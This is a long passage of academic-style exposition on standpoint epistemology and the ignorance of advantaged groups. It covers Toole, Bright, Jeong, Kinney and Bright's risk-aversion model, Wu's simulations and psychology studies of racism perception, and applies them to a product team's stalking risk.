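Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, defends the idea of an advantage by starting from a debate unrelated to oppression. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have always been about equally accurate, so neither has an obvious reason to trust her own answer more. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers* because they are equally likely to be right on the question. Following Thomas Kelly and Jennifer Lackey, Toole takes this to require that they have equally good evidence and are equally competent at using it.

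Toole defines an *epistemic advantage* as being more likely to be right because one has more relevant evidence or handles it more competently. If two friends disagree about a bill, and one has drunk too much wine or guessed without looking at it, they are no longer peers and the other has the advantage. People readily accept that weather forecasters have this advantage. Toole argues that marginalisation can bring it too, because oppressed people have evidence that others lack and may also acquire useful intellectual habits, such as the virtues Medina describes.

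Toole's definition has a gap, though, because it requires more evidence or more competence, and a person can have more of one and less of the other. If the friend who saw the bill is also the one who drank the wine, it is unclear whose answer to trust. Something like this is probably the normal case in a company. The woman in hiding knows far more about what stalkers do, and the engineer knows far more about how often the app sends out a location and how precise it is. Neither is the other's superior on whether the feature is safe, and they would do best to talk to each other.

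Toole also faces the objection that experts train for years, whereas being poor requires no training. She replies that the training comes later. What she calls *epistemic privilege* comes with a standpoint, which people reach through *consciousness-raising*, the shared work done in the women's groups of the 1970s. She compares this with a doctor and a patient who can read the same medical file, which records anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure. Similarly, two people may both know the term "sexual harassment", but only the one who has done consciousness-raising may recognise a case that the other sees as flirting.

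Toole concludes that being marginalised is neither necessary nor sufficient for this privilege, since anyone can train for it, but that it is necessary for some of the advantages that come with a position.

The comparison between marginalised people and experts is weakest on track records. Weather forecasters earn their reputations by whether their forecasts prove right, but Toole admits that it is difficult to say who has achieved a standpoint. She offers the Combahee River Collective as a clear case. In 1977 this group of Black lesbian feminists set out what both the white-led women's movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement had got wrong. But a group can also persuade itself of something false, and outsiders may find it hard to tell such a group from one that has recognised a mistake. For product harms, at least, a company could build a track record by recording what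 each reviewer predicts and comparing it with later complaints.

### Why the advantaged are not doomed to miss them

If Toole is right, advantaged people can learn to see what marginalised people see. The strong epistemic disadvantage thesis is the denial of this, and Tilton reconstructs the argument for it from two premises:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
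2. People without that standpoint face inescapable and important limits on what they can know about the oppression in question.
3. Therefore socially dominant people face such limits.

The first premise is that being marginalised is a requirement for having a standpoint. It appeals to people who deny that being marginalised guarantees a standpoint but still want to give it a special role. Sharon Crasnow states the requirement outright, as do Phoebe Friesen and Jordan Goldstein, who add critical reflection as the other requirement. Collins wrote that the outlook Black women develop from their shared experience is "unavailable to others". Hartsock thought that some positions in society prevent even well-meaning people from seeing how it really works. Harding explicitly rejects the premise, although some writers attribute it to her.

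The second premise is less contentious among standpoint theorists. According to Tilton, Elizabeth Anderson, Alison Wylie and Collins hold that a standpoint reveals important things, such as that people could change an arrangement that looks natural. Harding, Hartsock and Toole, among others, have held that people cannot get this insight any other way. On Tilton's reading, Collins and Hartsock accept both premises, though Collins later denied that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought.

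Few standpoint theorists state the conclusion, but Tilton finds it in Kate Manne's *Down Girl* (2018). Manne sets out to explain how misogyny keeps all women in their place, yet writes mostly about straight, white, cisgender women. She says her own privileged position means she would inevitably make a mess of it if she went further.

Tilton's main argument against the thesis compares two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published *Against Our Will*, which treated rape as a means of controlling women rather than as random violence. Angela Davis showed that the book also relied on the myth that Black men are especially prone to rape. Standpoint theory offers a good explanation, which is that Brownmiller's life had made sexism much more obvious to her than racism. But Gerda Lerner had already attacked the same myth in 1972, and explained how it supported a second myth about the promiscuity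 of Black women. If Brownmiller's race had made her mistake inescapable, Lerner would have made it too.

One such case refutes the claim that no advantaged person can see the connection, but it shows much less about how often they do. Lerner herself wrote that Black women had seen it very clearly and early. The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion, which Tilton also draws, that advantaged people can see such connections if they start from the experience of others, though they could hardly do so by reflecting on their own experience.

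Tilton also objects that the thesis gives people a comfortable excuse. People can't choose the position they were born into, so if it makes them ignorant, they are not to blame and need not try to learn. They may even get credit for admitting their limits in public. Meanwhile, the people with the least time and money have to do all the explaining. The thesis also conflicts with the work on active ignorance, because people would not need to protect ignorance they could not lose. Mills explicitly says that some white people overcome theirs.

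There can be decent moral reasons for keeping quiet. A well-paid researcher who builds a career on the suffering of people who cannot get into a university may be taking a place that should go to one of them. Tilton takes this concern seriously and suspects that many people mean this when they say they cannot know. But while it is a reason to make room for someone else, it does not excuse anyone from finding out about the harm.

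If none of the eight people on a company's team has ever had a stalker, that may explain why they did not think of the danger of stalking at first. It is a poor defence six months later, because by then they could have telephoned a refuge.

It is harder to say how much they would have to do. Mariana Ortega describes *loving, knowing ignorance*, in which white feminists read and cite women of colour, sincerely admire them, and still misunderstand them. Her remedy is to spend time with people, learn their language and share their activities. Few product managers will do this before a launch. Tilton replies that standpoints come in degrees. Someone who reads, asks questions and talks with the people concerned will usually understand more than someone who does none of this, even if they do much less than Ortega asks. *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (Larson, 2026) makes a similar case for allies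 who talk with and listen to members of a group. It draws on Lackey's idea that people can gain moral knowledge second-hand by talking through an experience with someone who had it, instead of just taking that person's word.

Milanovich suggests a more practical approach. If Elsabeth hired an assistant, that person would wait for the same lifts, look for the same door buttons, and gradually notice what she notices. Students at the University of Washington once campaigned for non-disabled people to pledge to use only the accessible paths on campus. The messaging-app team could try something similar by spending a week trying to hide their whereabouts from a colleague who has the app and knows their habits. They would probably learn within a few days how much a rough location reveals.

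Ortega's warning still matters because people with loving, knowing ignorance feel well informed. A team that has done its reading may feel confident, but that confidence doesn't show that it has read enough.

### Who decides what a group has understood

If a standpoint has to be achieved, somebody has to judge who has achieved it, and Bright objects that the judges will tend to be academics. As Milanovich quotes him, achieving a standpoint can come to mean agreeing with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". An expert could then speak for a group while dismissing most of its members as not yet understanding their own situation. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), Bright argues for a "naive" theory that drops the requirement of achievement. He borrows W. E. B. Du Bois's phrase "car window sociology" for claims about people whom the speaker has only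 driven past.

He proposes a democratic alternative, in which the standpoint of a marginalised group is whatever would win a hypothetical majority vote among all the affected members. Finding it out requires asking people.

Bright trusts the majority because of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each voter has the same greater-than-50% chance of being right, and the voters make their errors independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

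A majority of 101 voters who are each right only 40% of the time, however, is right about 2% of the time. This makes Milanovich's main objection serious. Marginalised groups are exposed to propaganda, advertising and pseudoscience like everyone else, and may have absorbed a low opinion of themselves or a false belief about another group. If so, their votes may be worse than chance, and their errors will not be independent because they share a source. A leader who may only report the majority's view could not challenge it. Bright maintains that real situations of oppression often meet the conditions for a trustworthy majority. Whether they do is a factual matter and presumably varies from one question to another.

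Milanovich also thinks Bright misdescribes what it means to achieve a standpoint. For Milanovich, a standpoint is an analysis that people keep revising, not a finished doctrine they sign up to, and it fails if it does not fit the experience of the group's members. This is a good reply to the charge of dogmatism but a weaker one to the charge of elitism. Milanovich says the deliberating community's standards will largely settle what counts as an achievement, so Bright can ask again who gets to deliberate. Milanovich concedes that the theory alone cannot prevent people from being shut out.

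The dispute matters to companies because a company can usually find an expert who agrees with it, and surveying the affected people offers some protection against that. But a majority vote is a bad way to discover a rare danger. If 950 out of 1,000 women like the location feature and the 50 who have had a stalker are horrified, a large majority still approves it. The company could restrict the vote to those 50, as Bright's reference to "affected" members might allow, but only after someone had realised that stalking was the problem.

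### Better individuals or a better mix

Companies often conflate two reasons for hiring people from marginalised groups. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) distinguishes them by their causal claims.

According to the *epistemic diversity thesis*, people from different backgrounds think differently, and this helps a group do better. Its members' biases are less likely to lead them to the same error, and together they have more information and notice more assumptions. None of them has to be a superior thinker. According to the *thesis of epistemic advantage*, by contrast, oppression makes certain people better inquirers, and a group improves by recruiting them.

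The better individual reviewer may not be the one who adds more to a panel. Suppose a new feature contains ten dangers and the seven people on a review panel all spot the same six. One candidate for the eighth seat would spot those six and one more. Another would spot only four, but two of them are dangers the panel misses. The first candidate spots more dangers, but the panel would catch eight with the second and only seven with the first.

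Jeong argues that standpoint theorists shift between a weak and a strong version of the advantage. In the weak version, oppressed people can see some things that others can't. This is plausible, but so can people with a degree in statistics, and it amounts to an argument for diversity. In the strong version, oppressed people are better inquirers across a whole field, such as development studies, than others with the same money, schooling and contacts.

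The usual argument for the strong version is *double vision*. Subordinate people have to learn how the dominant group sees the world while keeping their own view, so they have two views and others have only one. Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a novel by Barbara Neely, who solves a murder because she understands both her white employers' world and her own. Uma Narayan doubts that people often combine two views so completely. For instance, someone who grows up with a local language and is then made to learn a coloniser's rarely masters both.

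A sceptic can question the condition about money, schooling and contacts further, because these help people to know things and oppression takes them away. A child who leaves school at twelve may never learn the arithmetic needed to see through a loan agreement, however strong her incentive. Hunger makes it difficult to think. Hartsock wrote that housework and child-rearing under capitalism damage the minds of the people who do them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same work improves their understanding. Fear can also distort judgement. A woman whose former partner has stalked her through her phone might see a threat in every new feature. People in positions of advantage also learn true things, such as how a database works or what a safety feature would cost.

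This counts heavily against assuming that the gains from oppression outweigh the losses overall, though it does not refute the weak version. Jeong's comparison deliberately leaves out the losses, but an employer hires someone who has both the gains and the losses, including the effects of whatever schooling she was able to get.

Jeong points out that the strong version is also a risky argument for hiring. If a company favours marginalised applicants because they are likely to be better at the job, a critic can reply that it should test every applicant's ability directly and hire the best. The diversity argument avoids this objection, because the most useful addition to a group need not be its best member. But it supports hiring women only while the team is short of them, and it would equally support adding a man to a team of eight women. It also depends on members sharing what they know and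 listening to each other. Some researchers think mixed groups do this better because their members are less complacent about agreeing with one another, but Jeong notes experiments in which ethnically diverse groups did it worse.

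## Formal models of why the advantaged stay ignorant

Most of the arguments so far rest on examples, and a well-chosen example can make almost any mechanism look plausible. With a mathematical model, anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, then change a number to see what difference it makes. David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright use a model to ask whether a reasonable person would ever turn down free information about their own advantages. Jingyi Wu uses another to ask what happens to two groups' knowledge when one ignores the other.

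### Good's theorem

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that someone who always chooses the action with the highest expected value can never expect to do worse by accepting free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the proof in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. One of her examples is a photographer deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine.

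Suppose he can see a forecast for free on Saturday. If no forecast would change his plan, looking leaves him no worse off. He would change it only if the forecast made another plan look better. Choosing the best action for each forecast can't have a lower expected value than choosing one action for all of them, since he could still choose the same action every time.

As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) point out in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the theorem covers only ideal cases, where the evidence is free and the person is certain to reason correctly from it. In such cases, refusing to look at the evidence seems plainly irrational. What Mills called white ignorance then seems irrational too, wherever the facts about racial inequality are free to anyone who wants them.

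### Kinney and Bright's risk-averse agent

Kinney and Bright, in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, argue that this conclusion does not hold for people who are averse to risk. Many people would rather have $1 for certain than toss a coin for $2 or nothing, although the expected value is the same. The usual explanation is that the second dollar is worth less to them than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak allows for another, which is that someone may value both dollars equally and still give extra weight to how badly things could go. On her theory, people rank actions by their *risk-weighted expected value*, which for an action a is:

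REV(a) = V(a, s₁) + R(P(s₂) + … + P(sₙ)) × (V(a, s₂) − V(a, s₁)) + R(P(s₃) + … + P(sₙ)) × (V(a, s₃) − V(a, s₂)) + … + R(P(sₙ)) × (V(a, sₙ) − V(a, sₙ₋₁))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the possible states of the world, ordered from the one where a turns out worst to the one where it turns out best. V(a, s₁) is the value of doing a in state s₁, and P(s₂) is how likely the person thinks state s₂ is. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight. The *risk function*, R, sets that weight based on the chance of doing at least that well. R(0) is 0, R(1) is 1, and R never falls as the chance rises.

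If R(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected value. A risk-averse person has a convex R, which curves upwards and so weights chances between 0 and 1 at less than their face value. With R(x) = x², for example, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.25, and the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × $2 = $0.50.

Yong, in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, adapts Kinney and Bright's main example so that the person in it cares about someone else. John, a white man, is on a train when a passenger, Al, starts shouting racial slurs at another, Stacey. If John leaves, Stacey suffers, which is worth −50 to him. If he intervenes, he may calm things down, which is worth 0, or Al may turn on him as well, which is worth −250. The chance that Al turns on John is 0.1 if Al is biased in favour of white people and 0.5 if he is not. John thinks it 20% likely that Al is biased.

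Without further information, John puts the chance of escalation at (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.42. Intervening has an expected value of 0.42 × −250 = −105, so he would leave, which is worth −50. Now suppose he can first find out, at no loss to himself, whether Al is biased. If Al is biased, intervening is worth 0.1 × −250 = −25, so John should intervene. If Al is not, intervening is worth 0.5 × −250 = −125, so John should leave. Finding out first is worth (0.2 × −25) + (0.8 × −50) = −45, which is 5 better than leaving at once and consistent with Good's theorem.

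Now let John be risk-averse, with R(x) = x². If he finds out first, there is a 2% chance that Al is biased, John intervenes and Al attacks him anyway (−250). There is an 80% chance that Al is not biased and John leaves (−50), and an 18% chance that he intervenes successfully (0). His chance of doing at least as well as −50 is 0.98, and his chance of reaching 0 is 0.18. The risk-weighted value of finding out is:

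−250 + (0.98² × 200) + (0.18² × 50) = −250 + 192.08 + 1.62 = −56.3

| What John does | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, R(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | −50 | −50 |
| Intervenes at once | −105 | −165.9 |
| Finds out first, then chooses | −45 | −56.3 |

(Yong prints −181.1 for intervening at once. The formula gives −250 + 0.58² × 250, or about −165.9, which does not change the ranking.)

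So a risk-averse John does best to leave without finding out. Compared with leaving at once, finding out brings a 2% chance of ending up 200 worse off and an 18% chance of ending up 50 better off. In plain expected value, the possible loss counts for 4 and the possible gain for 9. The squaring raises the loss to about 7.9 and cuts the gain to about 1.6. Buchak discusses such cases in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) and calls the evidence that a person has reason to avoid "misleading", though it can be true. In John's case, Al really is biased, John relies on this, and Al attacks him anyway.

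Kinney and Bright's own version uses the same probabilities. John, who is white, is deciding whether to buy a $50 train ticket or borrow his roommate's pass and risk a $250 fine, and inspectors may be checking white passengers less closely. If John maximised expected value, he would pay up to $5 to learn whether the inspectors are biased. Because he is risk-averse, he would instead pay up to $6.30 to avoid finding out. Kelly, a person of colour with the same attitude to risk, should buy a ticket whether or not inspectors favour white people, because they are likely enough to check her pass closely either way. Learning about the bias wouldn't lead her to gamble. She therefore has no reason to avoid the information, so John's ignorance in the model depends on his advantage.

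Advantaged people can stay ignorant without being hostile or reasoning badly. Kinney and Bright imagine a white teenager who avoids reading about biased police searches because she might start carrying drugs if she knew how unlikely the police were to stop her. Her decision need not involve any thought about Black people. Even a committed anti-racist could avoid such facts if knowing them seemed unlikely to help the cause.

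### Objections to the risk-averse agent

John's avoidance depends on what he expects himself to do later. Once he knew that Al was biased, he would rate intervening at −47.5 and leaving at −50, so he would intervene. Beforehand, he rates the whole plan of finding out and acting on the answer at −56.3, so he stays ignorant to keep himself from carrying it out. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that Good's conclusion holds again if people can make *resolute* choices, which means settling on a plan and keeping to it. A resolute John could find out about Al and leave anyway, and he would be no worse off for knowing. In a company, this would hardly be an improvement, because a team that resolved to launch regardless of what a report on stalking contained would read the report, know about the harm and launch anyway.

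In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) raises a more general difficulty for Buchak. On common assumptions, rational people judge long courses of action rather than each choice separately, and Buchak's formula then recommends roughly what ordinary expected value does. A company that ships dozens of features a year could perhaps think this way, but it would be harder for a product manager whose promotion depends on one of them.

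People may also avoid facts about their advantages simply because the facts upset them. Kinney and Bright accept that guilt and distress often explain this avoidance. But they argue that even if a trainer removed all the bad feelings, a risk-averse person could still have a reason not to learn, and an employee with such a reason may nod and smile through the session without thinking about any of it. They conclude that reformers should change unequal arrangements directly instead of hoping for "an informed and benevolent elite". That is a broad conclusion to draw from an example about a train journey, and Yong thinks they draw it too quickly.

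### How easily the result changes

Yong keeps Buchak's formula but varies the numbers. With R(x) = x to the power of 1.1, which is still risk-averse, finding out is worth about −46.8. That is better than the −50 for not finding out, so John wants the information again. He stops wanting it when the power rises above about 1.3.

This example does not quite fit Yong's further claim that more risk-averse people will avoid information in at least as many cases as less risk-averse ones. With R(x) = x³, John would rate intervening at −67.75 even after learning that Al was biased. He would leave no matter what he learned, so he would have no reason to avoid the information. He prefers to stay ignorant only if the exponent is between about 1.3 and 2.1, and Kinney and Bright's choice of 2 is near the top of that range.

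Yong's most useful variation concerns timing. In the original example, John is already watching the harassment when he gets the chance to learn. Suppose instead that he comes across the information at home, and thinks there is only a 50% chance that he will ever face such a scene. If he declines to learn and would leave if it happened, his prospects are worth −50 + (0.5² × 50) = −37.5. If he learns now, the chance of the worst outcome is 1%, and the chance of an outcome worth 0 is 59% (50% that nothing happens and 9% that he intervenes successfully). The calculation is then:

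−250 + (0.99² × 200) + (0.59² × 50) = −250 + 196.02 + 17.41 = −36.6

Learning now scores higher, though by less than one point, because the risk function squares probabilities. When John is certain to face the scene, learning raises his chance of an outcome worth 0 from nothing to 18%, which squaring makes almost negligible. When he is only 50% likely to face it, learning raises his chance of an outcome worth 0 from 50% to 59%, and squaring gives much more weight to an increase that starts from 50%. His risk of the worst outcome has also halved.

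John prefers to learn as long as he thinks the chance of facing the scene is below about 61%. This threshold would rise to about 73% if he thought Al was 50% likely to be biased, and fall to about 58% if he thought Al was only 10% likely to be biased. Yong concludes that ignorance leads to more ignorance, because the people who least suspect a bias in their favour have reason to avoid the evidence in the most situations.

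### When a team should hear about a harm

Yong suggests teaching people about their advantages early in their schooling, or through games absorbing enough to distract them from the consequences. Either way, people would learn about their advantages before they have a decision to protect.

A product team can face a choice with the same structure as John's, although he avoids facts about his own advantages and the team would be avoiding facts about its users. Suppose the messaging-app team sees launching on schedule as the safe course for itself, and rebuilding the location feature as a gamble that might earn praise or might lose the company a year. If a report convinced the team's members that stalkers would use the feature, they would feel bound to take the gamble. They therefore have a reason not to read the report a week before the launch. A year earlier, before anyone had proposed a location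 feature, reading the same report would not have put anyone's plans at risk and might have been useful.

A company should therefore teach its staff about stalking before a launch decision depends on it, for instance when they join or before they plan the year's features. Nobody knows the threshold for a real team, and the 61% comes only from Yong's numbers. A team that has worked on contacts and locations for six years may also be nearly certain that the question will come up, so even a talk in January could be too late. Still, teaching staff early leaves time to change the design, which is a good reason to do it even if the model is wrong.

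Some dangers will show up only once there is a design to examine, so the company also needs a later review. If the model is right, the company should not let the team decide whether to hold that review.

### Wu's network of ignored colleagues

Most people learn a good deal from others. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu, 2023) models this by simulating a group of people who face the same problem and share their results, though some of them ignore what the others found.

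Suppose a company's designers are comparing two warnings that tell users when someone can see their location. They know that warning A works half the time. Warning B is new, and they know only that it works either slightly more often than A or slightly less. In fact it works more often, say 60% of the time. Each designer starts with a random level of confidence, between 0% and 100%, that B is better. In every round, those who are more than 50% confident test B and the rest test A. They then share their results and update their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A designer who is 70% confident in B and sees it work once becomes about 78% confident.

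The designers learn nothing about B from testing A, because they already know how well A works. If B does badly in a few early tests by chance, everyone may give up on it and never discover the mistake.

Wu divides the group into dominant members, who take account only of each other's results, and marginalised members, who take account of everyone's. The members are otherwise alike, with the same abilities and the same problem to solve. Wu defends this one-sidedness with evidence that people often ignore marginalised colleagues, who cannot safely ignore them in return. In Meera Deo's study of US law schools, one woman had counted more than ten occasions when her colleagues passed over her remark and then welcomed the same remark from a man.

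Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with groups of 3 to 18 members of whom between a sixth and two thirds were marginalised. In some runs everyone settled on the better option, B, in others everyone settled on A, and in others the marginalised members settled on B while the dominant members stayed with A. A split in which only the dominant members chose B could not last, because the marginalised members would keep hearing about the dominant members' successes with B until they changed their minds.

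Members of the marginalised group reached the truth more often and sooner than dominant members, and they chose the better option more often along the way. This is not very surprising, since they had more evidence and the only lasting disagreement between the groups was one in which they were right.

Wu also compares the divided group with one in which everyone listens to everyone. Marginalised members of the divided group reached the truth more often than members of the fully open group, although both had access to the same number of people's results. The open group sometimes abandons B too quickly because everyone sees the same poor results at once. In the divided group, the dominant members see fewer of those results, so some of them test B for longer, and the marginalised members can learn from those tests. But the divided group as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly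 than the open one, so Wu rejects the idea that ignoring people could be good policy.

These results depend on the set-up. The advantage over the open group is reliable only when the problem is hard enough to take more than about three rounds. When members mostly have contacts within their own group, as people often do, the marginalised members still reach the truth more often than the dominant ones, but they are no faster if they have no more contacts to learn from than the dominant members. If the dominant members discount the others' evidence instead of ignoring it, the two groups always end up agreeing, and the marginalised members' only advantage is that they get there sooner.

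The advantages also disappear if marginalised people cannot see the dominant group's results. In a commentary for the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, who introduced this kind of model to philosophy, gives the example of people shut out of education. Wu agrees, and adds that the dominant group gets all the advantages if it uses everyone's evidence but keeps its own to itself, as a company with secret research might. In the model, an advantage goes to whoever receives more evidence than they share, whether or not they are oppressed.

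The model shows one way the inversion thesis, that marginalised people know some matters better, could be true. Zollman calls it a "proof-of-possibility". But it leaves out the main reason the thesis holds in the stalking case. Wu's designers all face the same world and differ only in whom they listen to, whereas a woman in hiding knows things about the location feature because her life is different from theirs.

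The more relevant result for a company may be that dominant members learn less when they don't listen, and Wu thinks this could get worse. When dominant members discount marginalised members' evidence, the marginalised members would learn the truth more often if they stopped sharing that evidence. A tester whose colleagues routinely dismiss her reports has little reason to keep writing them, and if she stopped, her colleagues would know even less.

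### What it would take to test the models

Wu's ten thousand simulations measure how often simulated groups go wrong under the model's rules, not how often real groups do.

Kinney and Bright offer their argument only as a possible explanation of ignorance. They say that to learn whether it is the real one, researchers would need to find out whether people decline free information because it might lead them to take more risks, and whether members of advantaged groups overestimate the dangers they face, for example by thinking it unlikely that someone is biased in their favour. Criminologists have found that people who have never broken the law tend to overestimate the chance of punishment, but Kinney and Bright know of no study of whether this tendency is stronger among the advantaged. Their model also applies only when people are unsure whether an advantage exists, so it could not explain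 ignorance in apartheid South Africa, where the law spelled the advantages out.

An experiment on a different mechanism shows roughly what such a test looks like. The economist Roland Bénabou predicted that ignorance can be contagious. If other people's refusal to face a problem makes it worse, the truth becomes more frightening, and each person has more reason not to look. In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) put participants into groups and told them that they might have to listen to distressing screams at the end of the session. Each person could either find out at once whether the screams were coming or wait. The more members of a group chose to find out, the quieter any screams would be for everyone in it.

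The researchers told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had avoided finding out, and others that only 20% had. Of the participants told 80%, 33% avoided the information, compared with 24% of those told 20%. The average hides large differences between people. About 42% wanted the information regardless of what others did, and just under 9% never wanted it. Roughly 40% adjusted to the others, with half becoming less willing to find out when more people avoided it and half becoming more willing.

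Sonderegger and colleagues then simulated groups with different mixes of people. When everyone else in the group copied others' avoidance, raising the share of people who never want to know from 10% to 20% raised the typical share of avoiders from 22% to 100%. If product teams worked this way, one or two determined avoiders on a team of eight could be enough to keep the whole team from looking into a harm.

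But the experiment did not compare advantaged people with anyone else, and its participants were avoiding news about something that would happen to them. When a location feature goes wrong, it harms the users rather than the team. The team therefore would not feel the dread that seems to drive avoidance in the experiment, although fear of blame might replace it.

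## What psychological studies find about advantaged observers

Psychologists who compare people by social position have mostly asked white and Black Americans about racism. Surveys have long found that white Americans report less of it than Black Americans do, but this difference alone does not show which group is right.

### A history quiz with invented events

In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013) looked for a question about racism that has right and wrong answers. Their hypothesis, named after a Bob Marley song about knowing your history, is that white Americans see less racism today partly because they know less about past racism. The study grew out of Nelson's (2010) dissertation, *The Role of Knowledge of Racist History and Identity*, which gives more detail.

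Students read 30 statements about Black history, marked each one true or false, and rated how certain they were. Some statements were true, such as that the civil rights campaigner Medgar Evers was assassinated. Nelson had made up others, such as that a man named Paul Ferguson was shot outside his Alabama home for trying to integrate professional football. A student who suspected racism everywhere would mark both of these true, getting one right and one wrong, so the suspicion would not improve their score.

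Nelson scored the quiz with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. A *hit* is a true statement marked true, and a *false alarm* is an invented one marked true. The score is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so they score 0.

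| Marked "true" with at least moderate certainty | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Real events involving racism | 75% | 50% |
| Invented events involving racism | 30% | 31% |
| Real achievements | 64% | 25% |
| Invented achievements | 19% | 15% |

For the statements about racism, these average rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for Black students and 0.5 for white students. Nelson calculated d′ for each student and then averaged, which gives 1.44 and 0.62, a gap of 0.93 standard deviations. Black students recognised more of the real events and mistook invented events for real ones just as often. The difference claim predicts this pattern for harms, but these students were recalling past events.

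In the second half of the study, the students read 14 present-day cases and rated from 1 to 7 how far each was due to racism. These ratings had no correct answers to be checked against. In one case, a restaurant server attends to all the white customers before the only person of colour. In another, universities in California and Texas end affirmative action. For policies and institutions, Black students' ratings averaged 5.31 and white students' 3.76, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations (Nelson reports 1.13, which does not fit the averages). For isolated incidents, the averages were 5.86 and 4.87.

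Nelson then tested whether the gap in knowledge could account for the gap in ratings. Controlling for the history scores reduced the standardised link between race and ratings from 0.53 to 0.43 for policies and institutions, and from 0.36 to 0.27 for isolated incidents. Knowledge therefore accounted statistically for about a fifth of the first gap and a quarter of the second. This relationship may not be causal, since people who already suspect racism may read more about its history.

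The students also rated how glad they were to belong to their racial group. White students who were more glad saw less racism in policies and institutions and knew less about past racism. This looks like Medina's third vice, needing not to know. Black students who were more glad saw more racism but did not know more about past racism, so knowledge can't fully explain their ratings of racism either.

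The figures for achievements suggest that much of the white students' ignorance probably came from never having been told the facts. The gap between the groups was larger for achievements than for racism, at 1.42 standard deviations, and white students scored lower on achievements than on racism. Few people have much to lose by learning that a Black doctor found a way to extract plasma from blood, so self-interest is unlikely to explain why white students didn't know such facts.

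The white students were at the University of Kansas, while the published study drew its Black students from two historically Black universities. Nelson points out that many such universities require every student to take African American studies, so the difference between the groups may reflect what they were taught as much as their race. The published sample had 199 white students but only 74 Black students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism*.

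### Replications and history lessons

Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues (2019), in *Ignoring history, denying racism*, dealt with this problem by testing Black and white students at the same racially diverse university. Again, white students knew less about past racism, and this partly explained why they saw less systemic racism.

Strickhouser, Zell and Harris (2018) report two failed replications in *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism*, both run at another institution in a different region. The gap in knowledge was far smaller than in the earlier work and not statistically significant in either study, so it could not explain a difference in how much racism people saw. They suggest that region or institution may explain the conflicting results.

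Politics may partly explain differences in how much racism white people perceive. *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (Zell and Lesick, 2022) reports two preregistered studies in which 463 white adults took a history quiz. Republicans knew less about past racism than Democrats and saw less racism in the present. Because all the participants were white, race cannot explain this difference. *Ignorance of history may partly explain why Republicans perceive less racism* (Dolan, 2022) reports Zell's suggestion that Democrats' news sources cover past racism more often. Given these political differences, a university with many conservative white students might show a gap that a liberal one does not.

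Teaching experiments are better evidence of cause, because researchers decide at random who gets the lesson. In a second study by Bonam and colleagues, people who learned how US housing policy had discriminated acknowledged more systemic racism than a control group. In an experiment in *On the Intentionality of Cultural Products*, people who saw Black history displays typical of majority-Black settings perceived more racism, by 0.46 standard deviations, than people who saw displays from majority-white settings or no display.

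But people who see more racism don't necessarily judge it more accurately. Nelson describes an earlier experiment in which some white participants read about the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and about the FBI's intimidation of Black leaders. These participants then found a new conspiracy against Black Americans more plausible than did people who had read about Watergate or read nothing. The new conspiracy was probably the fictional one from the same team's previous study. If so, reading the history made participants more inclined to believe something untrue.

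Lessons about racism can also backfire. In *Perceptions of racism in voter suppression*, Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) taught some of their 243 participants about racism in the history of voting rules. The lesson worked best on Black and white participants for whom racial identity mattered little. White participants with a strong racial identity saw less racism after the lesson than similar people in the control group. In their other study, with 205 people, knowledge helped explain the racial gap only among those with a strong racial identity. Both results need repeating, because splitting samples of this size leaves rather few people in each group.

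The evidence therefore supports a fairly modest version of the Marley hypothesis. People who know more about past racism tend to perceive more racism today, and teaching them some history can increase how much they perceive. White Americans know less about this history than Black Americans in some samples but not others. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to explain what a product team overlooks would have to find out what that team knows about past racism.

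### Guessing the racial wealth gap

Estimates of wealth are easier to check, because government surveys measure it. In *Framing, Context, and the Misperception of Black–White Wealth Inequality*, Kraus, Hudson and Richeson (2022) asked 2,899 people in the United States how much wealth the average Black family has for every $100 held by the average white family. They compared the answers with a federal survey figure of $10.18. (Martín's figure of $5 comes from different data.) They used ten versions of the question to test whether the wording caused the mistakes.

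People overestimated Black wealth in all ten cases, by between $35 and a little over $60. These errors were large for psychology, at 1.03 to 1.68 standard deviations. The average guess was about $13 lower when people chose among pictures of piles of gold coins, and $15 higher when they were asked about 1963 as well as the present. Offering a $100 prize for the fastest correct answer lowered the average by $8, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

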